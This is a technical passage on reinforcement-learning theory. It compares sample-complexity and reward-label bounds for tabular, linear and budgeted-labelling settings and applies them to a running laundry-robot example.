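Setting that horizon requires knowing the span or an upper limit on it. Planning directly for the average reward avoids this requirement, but the bound then depends on the diameter, which is the expected time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. The diameter is never smaller than the span and can be far larger. If two identical laundry rooms are connected by a door that opens once in 1,000 attempts, the diameter is at least 1,000, but the span is the same as for one room because the robot loses nothing by staying where it is.

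### The standard bounds side by side

The last column of the table applies each formula to the running example. The horizon of 10 becomes γ = 0.9 for the discounted task. For the endless task, it becomes an assumed span of 10, and the permitted error is 0.02 per step.

| Environment | Samples, without constants and logarithms | Matching algorithm | Range of ε and conditions | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
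| Discounted | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions | Plug-in planning (Zurek and Chen) | Upper bound: all ε up to 1/(1 − γ). Lower bound: ε up to 1/(54(1 − γ)), sample sizes fixed in advance | 12.5 million transitions |
| Episodic, transitions depend on the step | H³SA/ε² episodes | BPI-UCBVI (Domingues and colleagues) | Lower bound: ε up to H/24, H at least 4, S at most about A^(H/3) | 12.5 million episodes |
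| Episodic, same transitions at every step | H²SA/ε² episodes | UCB-VI, for small ε | Lower bound: as in the row above | 1.25 million episodes |
| Average reward | SA × span/ε² transitions | Plug-in planning with a tuned discount (Zurek and Chen) | Lower bound: ε up to 1/128, sample sizes fixed in advance. Upper bound: span known, and every state reachable from every other, apart from states that the agent leaves for good under any policy | 12.5 million transitions |

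The number 12.5 million appears three times, but in one row it counts episodes. At ten steps per episode, that row comes to 125 million transitions, because the transition probabilities can change at each step and the learner has to learn ten separate sets of them. Choosing the wrong row therefore changes the estimate by a factor of ten even in this small case. The third row fits a project whose transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode, and its 1.25 million episodes again come to 12.5 million transitions.

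If a person had to judge every step, the second row would mean 125 million judgements. This figure omits the bound's constants, which the next calculation restores.

### Why the formulas give scaling and not budgets

Azar and colleagues state both of their bounds with explicit constants. For N state-action pairs, the upper and lower bounds on the number of transitions are

$$\frac{68\,N}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{12N}{\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{N}{8100\,(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{N}{72\,\delta}.$$

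With γ = 0.9, N = 500, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the upper bound is about 1.81 billion and the lower bound about 1,616. The bounds match up to constant and logarithmic factors, but here they differ by a factor of 1.1 million. Most of this gap comes from the constants in the two bounds, which contribute a factor of 68 × 8,100. The logarithms contribute the remaining factor of two.

The figure of 1,616 illustrates the size of the constants but isn't a guarantee. The theorem requires δ to be below δ₀/N for some constant δ₀ that the paper doesn't specify. For δ = 0.01 and N = 500, δ₀ would have to exceed 5. This condition is probably stricter than necessary, since the last lemma of the proof allows any δ up to 1/2, but Zurek and Chen found the gaps in that same lemma.

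Their own constants are further apart. Their lower bound doesn't cover an error of 0.5 when γ = 0.9, so the comparison below uses the largest error it covers, 5/27 (about 0.185).

| | Azar and colleagues | Zurek and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Values within 0.5 | A policy within 0.185 of the best |
| Lower bound, in transitions | 1,616 | 1,821 |
| Upper bound, in transitions | 1.81 billion | 271 billion |
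| Ratio | 1.1 million | 149 million |

For a policy within 0.5 of the best, the sharpest theorem of 2026 gives an upper bound of 37 billion, about twenty times the 2012 theorem's figure for estimating values. The older figure is therefore more useful here. This isn't a flaw in the newer work, which aimed to get the logarithms and the range of ε right. But a paper can report a better rate in its abstract and still give a worse number for a particular project.

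The number of transitions a given environment requires usually lies between the lower and upper bounds, which are far apart. In the environment that Azar and colleagues constructed, about a third of the 500 state-action pairs have an unknown probability of staying in the same state. A normal approximation suggests that estimating the values of all these pairs to within 0.5, with 99 per cent confidence, takes nearly 5,000 transitions per pair, or about 800,000 in total. That is 500 times the lower bound and less than a two-thousandth of the upper bound.

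The bound for the running example can also be made more precise than "12.5 million before constants". In their theorem, Domingues and colleagues divide H³SA/ε² by 3,456, but they reach that constant through loose simplifications, and they assume that δ is at most 1/16, which excludes the example's 0.1. An earlier line of the proof avoids both problems. Suppose the tree has 25 leaves, which uses 34 of the 100 states, and the agent can leave the waiting room at either of two moments. With five actions, there are 250 combinations of leaf, moment and action. The right one raises the chance of reaching the good state by 0.08. The good state gives reward for five steps, so finding the right combination adds 0.4 to the expected return, twice the permitted error. The proof then shows that the agent needs about 62 episodes per combination, or 15,600 in total.

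So in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least about 15,600 episodes on average to solve the running example. This lower bound is firm, and it is 800 times smaller than the 12.5 million episodes the bare formula gives. It is much less clear how many episodes are enough, because the constants in the upper bounds come from the proof techniques, and nobody has tried hard to reduce them.

The formulas reliably predict how the number of samples needed grows, but setting their constant to 1 does not give an estimate of the number itself. In the worst case, halving ε quadruples the number of samples, and doubling the number of states doubles it. Doubling the horizon multiplies the number of episodes by eight if ε stays at 0.2, but only by two if ε grows with the range of possible rewards. A team that has measured how many samples a small version of its task took can use these ratios to extrapolate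 to a larger version, provided that the larger version is hard in the same way.

### Environments too large to list

A hundred yes-or-no facts about a room distinguish about 10³⁰ states, so any bound with a factor of S, the number of states, is useless there. The learner has to generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't. Theorists therefore assume some structure that makes this possible and replace SA, the number of state-action pairs, with a measure of that structure.

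The best-understood case is the linear MDP. Each state-action pair has d known numerical features, and both the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features, with weights the learner doesn't know. Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan proved in 2020 that on the order of d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough, however many states there are. In 2023 He, Zhao, Zhou and Gu reduced this to d²H³/ε² for small ε, which matches a lower bound by Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári up to logarithmic factors. This bound has the same power of H as the tabular bound, with d² in place of SA.

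The bound contains d² even though the reward has only d weights to learn per step. A one-step example shows why. Suppose the learner chooses d features, each either +1/√d or −1/√d, and the unknown weights are each +ε/√d or −ε/√d. The best choice matches every sign and earns ε. Guessing earns 0 on average, so the learner has to get most of the signs right. But a single sign changes the reward by only 2ε/d. If each observed reward has noise with standard deviation 1, detecting a shift that small takes on the order of d²/ε² observations. Each observation helps with all d signs at once, so there is no third factor of d.

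In the running example, features reduce the count only if d² is below SA = 500, so d has to be 22 or less. With 20 features, the formula gives 10 million episodes instead of 12.5 million, a reduction that hardly justifies the assumption. Features help much more in large environments, where SA might be 10³⁰ and d might be 1,000. The count grows with d² only because the rewards are noisy. If they were exact, d labels with linearly independent features would determine all the reward weights at that step.

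Few tasks have exactly linear rewards and transitions. In 2013, Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for general classes of functions, such as those a neural network can represent. It measures how often a learner can fit the earlier data and still be noticeably wrong about a new input. A new input is independent of the earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and still differ noticeably on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each is independent of those before it.

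For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is about d, up to a logarithm, and for a table it is at most the number of entries. In one-step problems with a finite class, Russo and Van Roy's results imply a sample count of about the eluder dimension times the logarithm of the class size, divided by ε². For a suitably discretised linear class, both factors are about d, which again gives d²/ε². Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang extended the idea to longer tasks in 2020, with a count that is polynomial in these quantities and H. Their result requires the class to be closed under planning, which means that computing values one step back from any possible next-state values must give a function in the class.

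A class can be easy to describe and still have a very large eluder dimension. Suppose exactly one of a million inputs gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The class contains only a million functions, so twenty bits are enough to name any of them. But its eluder dimension is 999,999, because the learner may try 999,998 inputs, see only zeros, and still not know which of the last two gives the reward.

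### When a compact description doesn't help

A learner can need exponentially many episodes even when the optimal values are linear. Wang, Wang and Kakade's *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* proves this with a construction simple enough to follow in full. Linear MDPs can be learned with fewer episodes, but they make the much stronger assumption that the transitions are linear too.

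It relies on the fact that a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If one picks length-1 vectors at random, with every coordinate equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, one can pick at least about e^(d/64) before any two have an inner product outside the range from −1/4 to 1/4. For d = 1,000, that is about 6 million vectors.

The environment has one state and one action for each vector, plus an exit where the agent stays and earns nothing more. One action, with vector v\*, is secretly the good one. In state i, define for each action j

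$$p_{ij}=\tfrac12+\langle v_i,v_j\rangle,$$

which always lies between 1/4 and 3/4. (An action isn't available in the state with the same vector.) Before the last step, an ordinary action j takes the agent to state j with probability p_ij and to the exit otherwise, and it costs p_ij/2. The good action takes the agent straight to the exit but pays p_i\* immediately.

The best plan in state i is to take the good action at once, which is worth 1/2 + ⟨v_i, v\*⟩. Now consider an ordinary action j followed by the best plan. Its value is

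$$-\frac{p_{ij}}{2}+p_{ij}\left(\tfrac12+\langle v_j,v^*\rangle\right)=p_{ij}\,\langle v_j,v^*\rangle.$$

The two halves cancel, leaving a sum of the known features p_ij·v_j weighted by the coordinates of v\*. The same formula gives the right value for the good action, because v\* has length 1. At the last step, the construction sets the reward equal to this formula. The optimal values are therefore exactly linear in d known features. Once these values are known, the best action is easy to recognise, because its value is at least 1/4 and any other action's is at most 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.

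A learner can find v\* only by happening to try the good action or by surviving to the last step, where the reward depends on v\* regardless of the action taken. Before that step, ordinary actions give the same rewards and transitions no matter which action is good, so trying one only rules out one candidate.

Reaching the end of the task and searching through the candidate actions are both slow. The agent survives each step with probability at most 3/4, so in a task of 100 steps it reaches the end at most once in about 2 trillion episodes. It tries only about four actions per episode on average before it exits, so with 6 million candidates it needs around 750,000 episodes to try half of them. Doubling d squares the number of candidates, so the search time grows exponentially with d, while the time needed to reach the end grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. The agent can use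 whichever method is faster, so the number of episodes it needs is exponential in the smaller of d and H.

A bound that grows exponentially can still be small. In a task of 10 steps, the agent can survive to the end in up to 7.5 per cent of episodes, so the argument rules out almost nothing. The bound is restrictive for long tasks with many features.

This result doesn't contradict the bounds for listed states, because S and A are exponential in d here. It doesn't contradict the result for linear MDPs either, because the features predict the values perfectly but not the next state. Action j can lead only to state j, but a weighted sum of the features of nearly perpendicular vectors would also give the other states a little probability.

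A simulator removes this difficulty, because the learner can jump to the last step, ask for the rewards of d pairs with linearly independent features, and solve d equations for v\*. For d = 1,000, this takes 1,000 exact labels. But this remedy depends on the gap between the best action and the others. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2021 that if the optimal values are linear but the gap may be small, even a learner with a simulator can need exponentially many samples. In 2020, Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang showed that the difficulty also arises if the features represent the optimal values only approximately, as they would in practice.

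Even if a modest neural network can represent a task's optimal values, the learner may not be able to find them without further structure, such as features that predict transitions or a function class closed under Bellman backups. Anyone who quotes d²H³/ε² for a real project assumes some such structure.

### What makes a particular environment easier

The bounds so far apply to the hardest environment in each class. An instance-dependent bound contains quantities that vary between environments, and it can be far lower when those quantities are favourable.

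The number of reward labels needed depends partly on the gap between the best action and the others. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that bandits require about one over the square of this gap in tries. The rule carries over, with more bookkeeping, to each state and step of a longer task.

In a longer task, the number of episodes needed also depends on how easily the agent can reach each state. Suppose no policy reaches a certain state with probability above W. A mistake there lowers the total value by at most W times the local loss, so the learner can tolerate a local error of ε/W and needs about W²/ε² tries of each action. Each try takes at least 1/W episodes on average, so the total is about W/ε² episodes per action. A state that comes up at most once in a hundred episodes therefore needs about a hundredth as many episodes as one the agent can always reach.

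*Beyond No Regret* combines gaps and reachability in one measure of complexity and gives an algorithm that attains it. It also proves that low-regret algorithms cannot in general do as well, because a learner must try a bad action often to rule it out quickly, and low-regret algorithms avoid bad actions. For a team that only cares about the final policy, a standard low-regret algorithm may therefore waste samples on an easy environment, even though it is optimal in the worst case.

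When an estimate is an average over next states, its error also depends on how much the value varies among them. In the inequality that Chen and colleagues use, the leading term of the error is proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The remaining term shrinks faster, in proportion to the number of samples. In the hard environment of Azar and colleagues with γ = 0.9, the next state has a value of either 7.5 or 0, and the variance is about 2. When the laundry robot reaches into the basket, with the same discount factor, the two possible next states differ in value by only 0.58, and the variance is about 0.054. For the same precision in the leading term, the robot needs about a thirty-seventh as many samples as the hard environment requires. If an action always has the same outcome, as folding does, one try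 is enough to learn the transition.

Zanette and Brunskill turned this into a regret bound for whole tasks in 2019. Their algorithm doesn't need the variance in advance, and the bound's leading term shrinks in environments where the next state makes little difference.

A small span also lowers the bound in discounted tasks. In one version of Zurek and Chen's bound, the span of the optimal values replaces one of the three factors 1/(1 − γ). If all states in the running example had optimal values within 2 of each other, the bound would fall from 12.5 million transitions to 2.5 million. The span is small when the agent can recover from mistakes, as when the robot drops a shirt and loses only a step or two. Permanent mistakes make the span large, and every hard environment in this section contains a state from which the agent never returns.

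These bounds are hard to use for planning because they depend on gaps and variances, which are among the things the learner has to estimate. An algorithm can exploit an easy environment by stopping as soon as its confidence intervals are narrow enough. But a person who has to fix a budget beforehand must either guess the gaps, perhaps from a pilot run, or use the worst-case bound.

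## Working out how many samples need a reward label

The standard formula gives up to 125 million steps for the running example, which would require as many labels if a person judged every step. That figure is a sample complexity. Query complexity counts only the labels, so a lower bound on samples is not necessarily a lower bound on query complexity.

Kong and Yang make a strong claim about labels. They write that standard algorithms must query the reward at a number of state-action pairs that is at least polynomial in d and 1/ε, where d measures the complexity of the transitions. The query complexity of their own method depends on neither quantity. A remark later in the paper puts the minimum for standard algorithms at the order of

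$$\frac{\max\{\dim_R,\dim_P\}^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where dim_R and dim_P measure the complexity of the reward function and of the transitions. They don't derive this bound but refer to three papers from 2020. It is easy to read the claim as "reinforcement learning needs this many human judgements", and that reading is wrong.

### What the claim covers

An algorithm that takes a reward label at every step uses as many labels as steps, so any lower bound on its steps is also a lower bound on its labels. The bound on labels follows from how the algorithm collects its data and doesn't show that the task needs that many.

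The lower bound of Azar and colleagues can't show this either, because the learner in their hard environments already knows the rewards. It only has to estimate a transition probability, which takes many transitions but no reward labels. The same is true of the environment of Domingues and colleagues, where the only unknown is how to reach the good state.

The term dim_P has the same problem. Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station through a crowded building. The transitions are very complex, so the formula gives a large number. But the designer can write the reward function in one line, as 1 at the station and 0 elsewhere. A lower bound on the number of labels every algorithm needs therefore cannot grow with the complexity of the transitions alone.

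Even a standard algorithm needs few human labels if the program stores them. Suppose UCB-VI runs for 125 million steps in the running example and labels are exact. A person labels each entry of the reward table the first time it comes up, and the program reuses that label whenever the entry comes up again. The algorithm still receives a reward at every step and keeps its guarantee, but the person gives at most 5,000 labels. Storing labels only helps if entries recur. With 10³⁰ states, hardly any state comes up twice, so the learner has to save labels by exploiting structure in the reward function.

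Theorists often leave labels out of the sample count because labels add little to the total in their setting. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, assume that the learner knows the rewards. According to a footnote, learning them would take SA extra samples if they are observed exactly and on the order of SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) if they are noisy. The noisy case takes this many because an error of (1 − γ)ε in every reward can add up to ε over the effective horizon, so the learner has to average enough labels to estimate each reward to within (1 − γ)ε.

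In the discounted version of the running example, the footnote's formulas give 500 exact labels or 1.25 million noisy ones, compared with 12.5 million transitions. Labels account for nearly all of the cost if people produce them and a simulator produces the transitions for almost nothing, even though Agarwal and colleagues call the number of labels a lower-order term.

### Exact labels

The number of labels a task needs depends mainly on what each label reveals. The calculations below for exact, yes-or-no and graded labels are derivations for the running example, not published theorems.

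With exact labels, 5,000 are always enough, because the reward table has 5,000 entries. If the rewards don't change from step to step, 500 are enough. To see whether a learner may need that many, suppose it knows all the transitions and they are deterministic. From a single start state, the five actions lead to five different states, and those lead to 25. By the fourth step the agent can be in any of the 100 states, and it then stays in that state until the end. Steps 4 to 10 contain 100 × 5 × 7 = 3,500 entries, and the agent can reach any of them with certainty.

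Suppose one of these entries, chosen at random, has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. Until the learner queries the rewarded entry, every label it receives is 0 and rules out only the entry queried. A policy that misses the reward loses 1, which is five times the permitted error. A learner that hasn't found the reward could still choose a good policy by chance, but a single policy can reach at most eight of these entries with the required probability of 0.8. To succeed in nine runs out of ten, the learner therefore has to query at least 3,142 entries.

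Without any structure, most of the table may need a label even if the learner knows the transitions perfectly. If the labels are exact, the learner never needs more than one per entry, or 5,000 in total, however small ε is. Ten times the accuracy may require more simulation, but it does not raise this limit.

### Yes-or-no labels

Suppose the true rewards are 0 or 1, and each label is correct 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The learner can collect n labels for each entry and take the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability that the majority is wrong. With a margin m, this probability is at most

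$$e^{-2nm^2}.$$

Here m = 0.3, so the bound is e^(−0.18n). For all 5,000 majorities to be right with probability at least 0.9, it is enough that 5,000 × e^(−0.18n) is at most 0.1. This gives n ≥ ln(50,000)/0.18 = 60.1, so 61 labels per entry suffice, or 305,000 in total. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the chance of a wrong majority, and using exact binomial probabilities instead reduces the number to 39 per entry, or 195,000 in total.

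Most entries don't need that many labels. If the first ten all agree, there is little point in collecting another 29. Suppose the learner collects one label at a time and stops when one answer leads the other by k votes. A correct label is four times as likely as an incorrect one, so the probability that the wrong answer reaches this lead first is 1/(1 + 4^k). For a lead of 8, that is about 1 in 65,000. The right answer's lead grows by 0.6 votes per label on average, so reaching 8 takes about 13 labels.

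| Accuracy of a label | Labels per entry, fixed in advance (Hoeffding) | Total | Lead at which to stop | Average labels per entry | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 27 | 135,000 | 4 | 4.4 | 22,000 |
| 80% | 61 | 305,000 | 8 | 13.3 | 67,000 |
| 60% | 541 | 2.7 million | 27 | 135 | 675,000 |

Stopping early saves at least about three quarters of the labels, provided that the team can send its questions one at a time and knows a lower limit on the accuracy. A better rule could save only a limited amount more. The divergence argument for bandits shows that a learner that succeeds in all the environments with one hidden reward, and also in one with no reward, needs at least about 9,600 labels on average at 80 per cent accuracy, compared with the 67,000 in the table.

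The permitted error ε does not appear in the table because the true reward is either 0 or 1 and the margin is fixed, so a limited number of votes is enough to determine an entry permanently. ε is absent from the query complexity of Kong and Yang's method for the same reason. They point out that ε can be arbitrarily small while the margin is a constant, and count this as an advantage over standard algorithms. But a standard algorithm gets the same advantage for listed states if it stores a majority vote for each entry. Both methods get the advantage from the assumption about the labels and would lose it without that assumption.

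### Graded labels

Now suppose a reward can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each label is a noisy report of it. For instance, a fold's reward might be the share of customers who would accept it, and each label is one customer's verdict. A learner may then have to distinguish a fold that 50 per cent accept from one that 54 per cent accept, which takes many more labels than distinguishing 20 from 80 per cent.

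The bandit bound of Mannor and Tsitsiklis gives the order of magnitude. Let the learner know the transitions, and let them be as simple as possible: at every step the agent lands in one of the 100 states at random, whatever it did before. The task is then a collection of SH = 1,000 unrelated bandits with five actions each. The policy may lose 0.2 over ten steps, so it may lose ε/H = 0.02 per step on average. If one action in each bandit is better than the others by 0.04, the learner has to find it in about half of the bandits. Finding an action that is ahead by an amount of order ε/H takes on the order of A/(ε/H)² labels, and with SH bandits the total is of order

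$$SH\times\frac{A}{(\varepsilon/H)^2}=\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the running example, this is 12.5 million labels. The figure is consistent with the footnote in Agarwal and colleagues, which gives 1.25 million for rewards that are the same at every step. The example has ten separate reward tables, so it needs ten times as many labels.

Like the earlier formulas, this one describes how the number of labels grows, and its result of 12.5 million is a poor estimate of the number needed. In the environment just described, a learner that divides its labels equally among all entries needs about 160 per entry by a normal approximation, or about 800,000 in total. That is about a sixteenth of the formula's result, but still more than four times the 195,000 labels needed with a fixed number of votes per entry when rewards are 0 or 1 and labels are 80 per cent correct.

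With graded labels, halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed in the worst case. A team can sometimes avoid this by asking a yes-or-no question that most people will answer correctly, such as "Did the robot fold the shirt?" The number of labels needed then doesn't depend on ε. "How well did the robot fold it?" has no clear cut-off between success and failure, so each further gain in quality takes more labels. But the yes-or-no question gives an acceptable fold the same reward as an excellent one.

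### Published bounds on labels alone

Few published lower bounds count labels separately. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, study learners that act for T rounds but may ask for the reward in at most B of them. The learner goes on acting and losing reward in rounds without a label. For a bandit with A actions, they prove that every learner has an expected regret of at least

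$$\frac{1}{140}\,\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{A}{B}},\;T\right\}$$

on at least one bandit. The bound also holds if the learner respects the limit only on average. In a second version, the actions have different labelling costs. The sum of these costs then replaces A, at the price of a logarithmic factor, and B becomes a budget in the same unit, such as minutes of a labeller's time.

To turn this into a number of labels, divide by T. If the average loss per round is to be at most ε, then

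$$B\;\ge\;\frac{A}{(140\,\varepsilon)^2}.$$

T has dropped out, so extra unlabeled rounds cannot make up for missing labels. But the conversion is valid only for ε below 1/140, or about 0.007, because above that the second term in the minimum applies and the bound no longer restricts B. The theorem establishes how the number of required labels grows but is nearly useless for setting a budget. It gives no minimum for the running example, which permits a loss of 0.02 per step. With five actions and ε = 0.001, it requires 255 labels, while the formula without constants, A/ε², gives 5 million.

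For linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, Efroni and colleagues prove a lower bound of dT/(80√B). The same conversion gives

$$B\;\ge\;\frac{d^2}{(80\,\varepsilon)^2}.$$

With d = 20 and ε = 0.02, this is 156 labels, compared with one million from d²/ε². The paper also gives algorithms whose regret matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors.

The linear bound shows that the dim_R²/ε² part of Kong and Yang's formula is a minimum for noisy graded labels, whatever the algorithm. A linear bandit has no transitions to learn, only a reward with d unknown weights, but the number of labels it needs still grows as d²/ε². The other part, dim_P²/ε², is a minimum only for algorithms that ask for a label at every step.

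The lower bound in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) applies to a learner that chooses from a given class of policies, such as all policies that a certain neural network can represent. "Agnostic" means that the class need not contain an optimal policy, so the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in the class. The number of samples needed depends on the class's spanning capacity, which is roughly the largest number of different state-action pairs that its policies can together reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. Five policies that each always repeat one action have a spanning capacity of at most 5, however large the environment is.

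The proof takes an environment in which the policies reach as many pairs as possible and tells the learner all its transitions. It hides only the rewards, which are non-zero only at those pairs. Each policy passes through exactly one of the pairs, so its value is the reward there. Choosing a policy is then the same as choosing an action in a bandit with as many actions as the spanning capacity, and the bandit bound gives a minimum of order

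$$\frac{\text{spanning capacity}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac1\delta.$$

Li states this as a lower bound on calls to a simulator that returns a next state and a reward. The learner already knows the next states, so it learns only from the rewards, and the lower bound applies to reward labels. For a spanning capacity of 1,000 and an error of 2 per cent of the range of total reward, the formula gives 2.5 million labels, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

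An algorithm in the thesis comes within a factor of about H times the logarithm of the number of policies of the lower bound. Each time it samples the environment, it follows every branch that at least one policy in the class would take and ignores the rest. It then uses the same data to evaluate all the policies.

A policy class can be easy to describe and still have a large spanning capacity. Li shows that the spanning capacity of linear policies can be exponentially large. Restricting the learner to a simple form of policy may therefore not save any labels in the worst case. Knowing something about the reward is more useful.

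### When to ask for a label

A learner with a limited label budget also has to decide in which rounds to ask for a label. The simplest rule, called greedy, is to ask whenever the budget allows it. When no label is available, the learner replays a policy chosen at random from its labelled rounds. Efroni and colleagues show that this works surprisingly well if each round's situation, or context, is drawn independently at random and the budget doesn't depend on what happens. In a bandit with no contexts, no strategy is better than using the whole budget at the start.

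The greedy rule fails when an adversary chooses the contexts. Suppose a robot sees either a shirt or a towel in each round and has two ways of folding each. The budget grows by one label in a random half of the rounds. The adversary presents a shirt in exactly those rounds and a towel in all others. The greedy learner uses each label immediately on a shirt, so it never has one left for a towel. It therefore never learns which way of folding towels is better, and its regret is at least T/4, even though it receives a label in half of the rounds.

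The same thing can happen without a malicious opponent. It happens if the contexts are random but labels become available only when shirts arrive, for instance because the labellers work during the day and most towels arrive at night. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the learner would use those on shirts too.

Efroni and colleagues' remedy is confidence-budget matching. The learner keeps a confidence interval for each action, which narrows as labels come in, and it asks for a label only if the interval of the action it has just taken is wider than a threshold. The threshold is proportional to 1/√B(t), where B(t) is the total budget it has received by round t. For a bandit with A actions, the rule is approximately

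$$\text{ask if}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{A}{B(t)}},\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad n\le\frac{B(t)}{A},$$

where n is the number of labels the learner already has for that action. With a budget of 1,000 labels and five actions, each action can use about 200. The learner can't overspend, because the five shares add up to the budget. In the example with shirts and towels, it stops asking about shirts once they have used their share, and the rest is still there when a towel arrives.

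The rule also limits the loss in rounds without a label. The underlying algorithm is optimistic, which means that it takes the action whose interval has the highest upper end. This upper end is at least as high as the true reward of the best action, as long as the intervals are correct. The action's own reward can't be below the lower end of its interval, so the loss is at most the interval's width. The learner skips a label only when this width is below about √(A/B(t)). The total regret is therefore of order

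$$\sqrt{AT}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{A}{B(t)}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary controls the budget. Versions for linear bandits and for longer tasks also tolerate an adversary that chooses the contexts or start states.

If a labelling team delivers 100 labels after every 10,000 rounds, the learner gets 1% as many labels as it would with one in every round, and by the formula its regret is about ten times as high. Timing also matters, because if the whole budget arrives at the end, the learner has already lost reward in nearly every round. But knowing the delivery dates in advance doesn't improve the worst-case rate, since the rule matches the lower bound without using future budgets.

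### One label per episode

In a longer task, the learner watches the whole episode and may then ask about any of its steps. With confidence-budget matching, it asks about an entry of the reward table if the interval for that entry is wider than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{B(t)}}+\frac{SAH}{B(t)},$$

where L is the number of entries with a non-zero reward. The learner has to know L or an upper limit on it. Without such knowledge, L is SAH, or 5,000 in the running example. With 12.5 million labels, the first term of the threshold is then 0.02, which is exactly the loss that the running example permits per step.

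Efroni and colleagues prove that the regret over T episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3T}+H^3S^2A+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sqrt{\frac{LH^2}{B(t)}}+\frac{SAH^2}{B(t)}\right),$$

again up to logarithms. If the budget grows by one label per episode and L = SAH, the sum is of the same order as √(SAH³T), apart from smaller terms. The usual protocol takes a label at each of the H steps. One label per episode is enough to keep the same worst-case rate, and in the running example this saves nine labels out of ten.

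If all B labels are available from the start, having only B of them adds about √(SAH³/B) to the average loss per episode. This equals ε when B = SAH³/ε², which is 12.5 million, as in the derivation for graded labels. The order of magnitude is therefore right as both an upper and a lower bound, up to logarithmic factors.

The number of episodes can be much larger than the number of labels. The term H³S²A is 50 million in the running example, so limiting its contribution to 0.2 per episode takes 250 million episodes, or 2.5 billion steps. The extra episodes need no extra labels, so with 12.5 million labels, a person would judge one step in 200.

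The saving is larger if most rewards are zero. Labels lie between 0 and 1 in this model, so an entry with an average of 0 always gives the label 0. Suppose the learner knows that at most 50 of the 5,000 entries are non-zero, but not which ones. The term with L is then only 125,000 labels, and the last term, SAH²/B, is 250,000. Before constants and logarithms, the larger term is a fiftieth of the 12.5 million.

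### Clear winners and ties

A worst-case rule can waste labels, and any money paid for them, on an easy task. In *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021) criticise confidence-budget matching, which they helped to invent, for this reason. If the budget is far larger than the number of rounds, the learner requests a label in every round, even when one action has long been clearly the best.

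How soon the learner can stop requesting labels depends on whether there is a single best action. Merlis and colleagues show that if there is, the number of labels only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Suppose there are two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. For long runs, their lower bound is 8 ln(T)/0.1² labels for the two actions together. For a million rounds, this is about 11,000 labels, or roughly one every 90 rounds.

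These labels must cover both the best action and the other one. In the usual analysis of bandits, the learner sees a reward whenever it acts, and playing the best action adds no regret, so the analysis doesn't need to count those plays. If each label must be paid for, the learner has to estimate both mean rewards to within about half the gap between them before it can stop requesting labels for either action.

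If two actions tie for the best, logarithmic growth in the number of labels is no longer enough under standard assumptions about the noise. However many labels the learner collects, one action might still be better by an amount too small to detect. Even a tiny difference adds up over an unlimited number of rounds, so the learner has to keep requesting labels. A project that needs only an ε-optimal policy can stop once the labels show that both actions are within ε of the best, and then use either one.

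Merlis and colleagues also analyze learning with very few labels. For example, with five actions and the same kind of noise, one action may be 0.1 worse than the best. A learner that labels this action fewer than five times on average will play it in at least a tenth of all rounds, however long it runs. This holds for every learner that plays the best action at least as often as random choice would on every bandit of this kind. Their algorithm avoids both extremes. It requests labels less and less often as its estimates separate, and it works without advance knowledge of whether there is a tie.

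## Exploring first and asking for rewards afterwards

A learner can finish all of its exploring before anyone labels rewards. In the first phase, it moves through the environment without rewards and records transitions. In the second, a person labels some of the recorded state-action pairs, a program fits a reward function to the labels, and dynamic programming computes a policy from that function and the estimated transition probabilities. If a team later wants its robot to sort shirts instead of folding them, it can reuse the recorded transitions and needs only new labels.

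### Exploring without a reward

Without a reward, nothing directs the agent to any particular state. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) solves this with made-up rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, its algorithm sets the reward to 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and an ordinary learning algorithm looks for policies that collect it. The agent then picks its action in that state at random, so that every action gets tried. The running example has 1,000 combinations of state and step, so it takes 1,000 such learning runs. The algorithm then repeatedly draws one of the learned policies at random, plays an episode with it and stores the transitions. It estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.

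No algorithm can collect much data on states that are nearly impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it with probability above ε/(2SH²), which is 1 in 100,000 in the running example. Even if all 1,000 combinations of state and step were that rare and reaching any of them meant losing the full reward of 10, ignoring them would add at most 1,000 × 10/100,000 = 0.1 to the error, half of what is permitted. For all other states, no policy visits a state-action pair more than 2SAH = 10,000 times as often as the stored episodes do. A factor of 5,000 comes from dividing the episodes among 1,000 targets and five actions.

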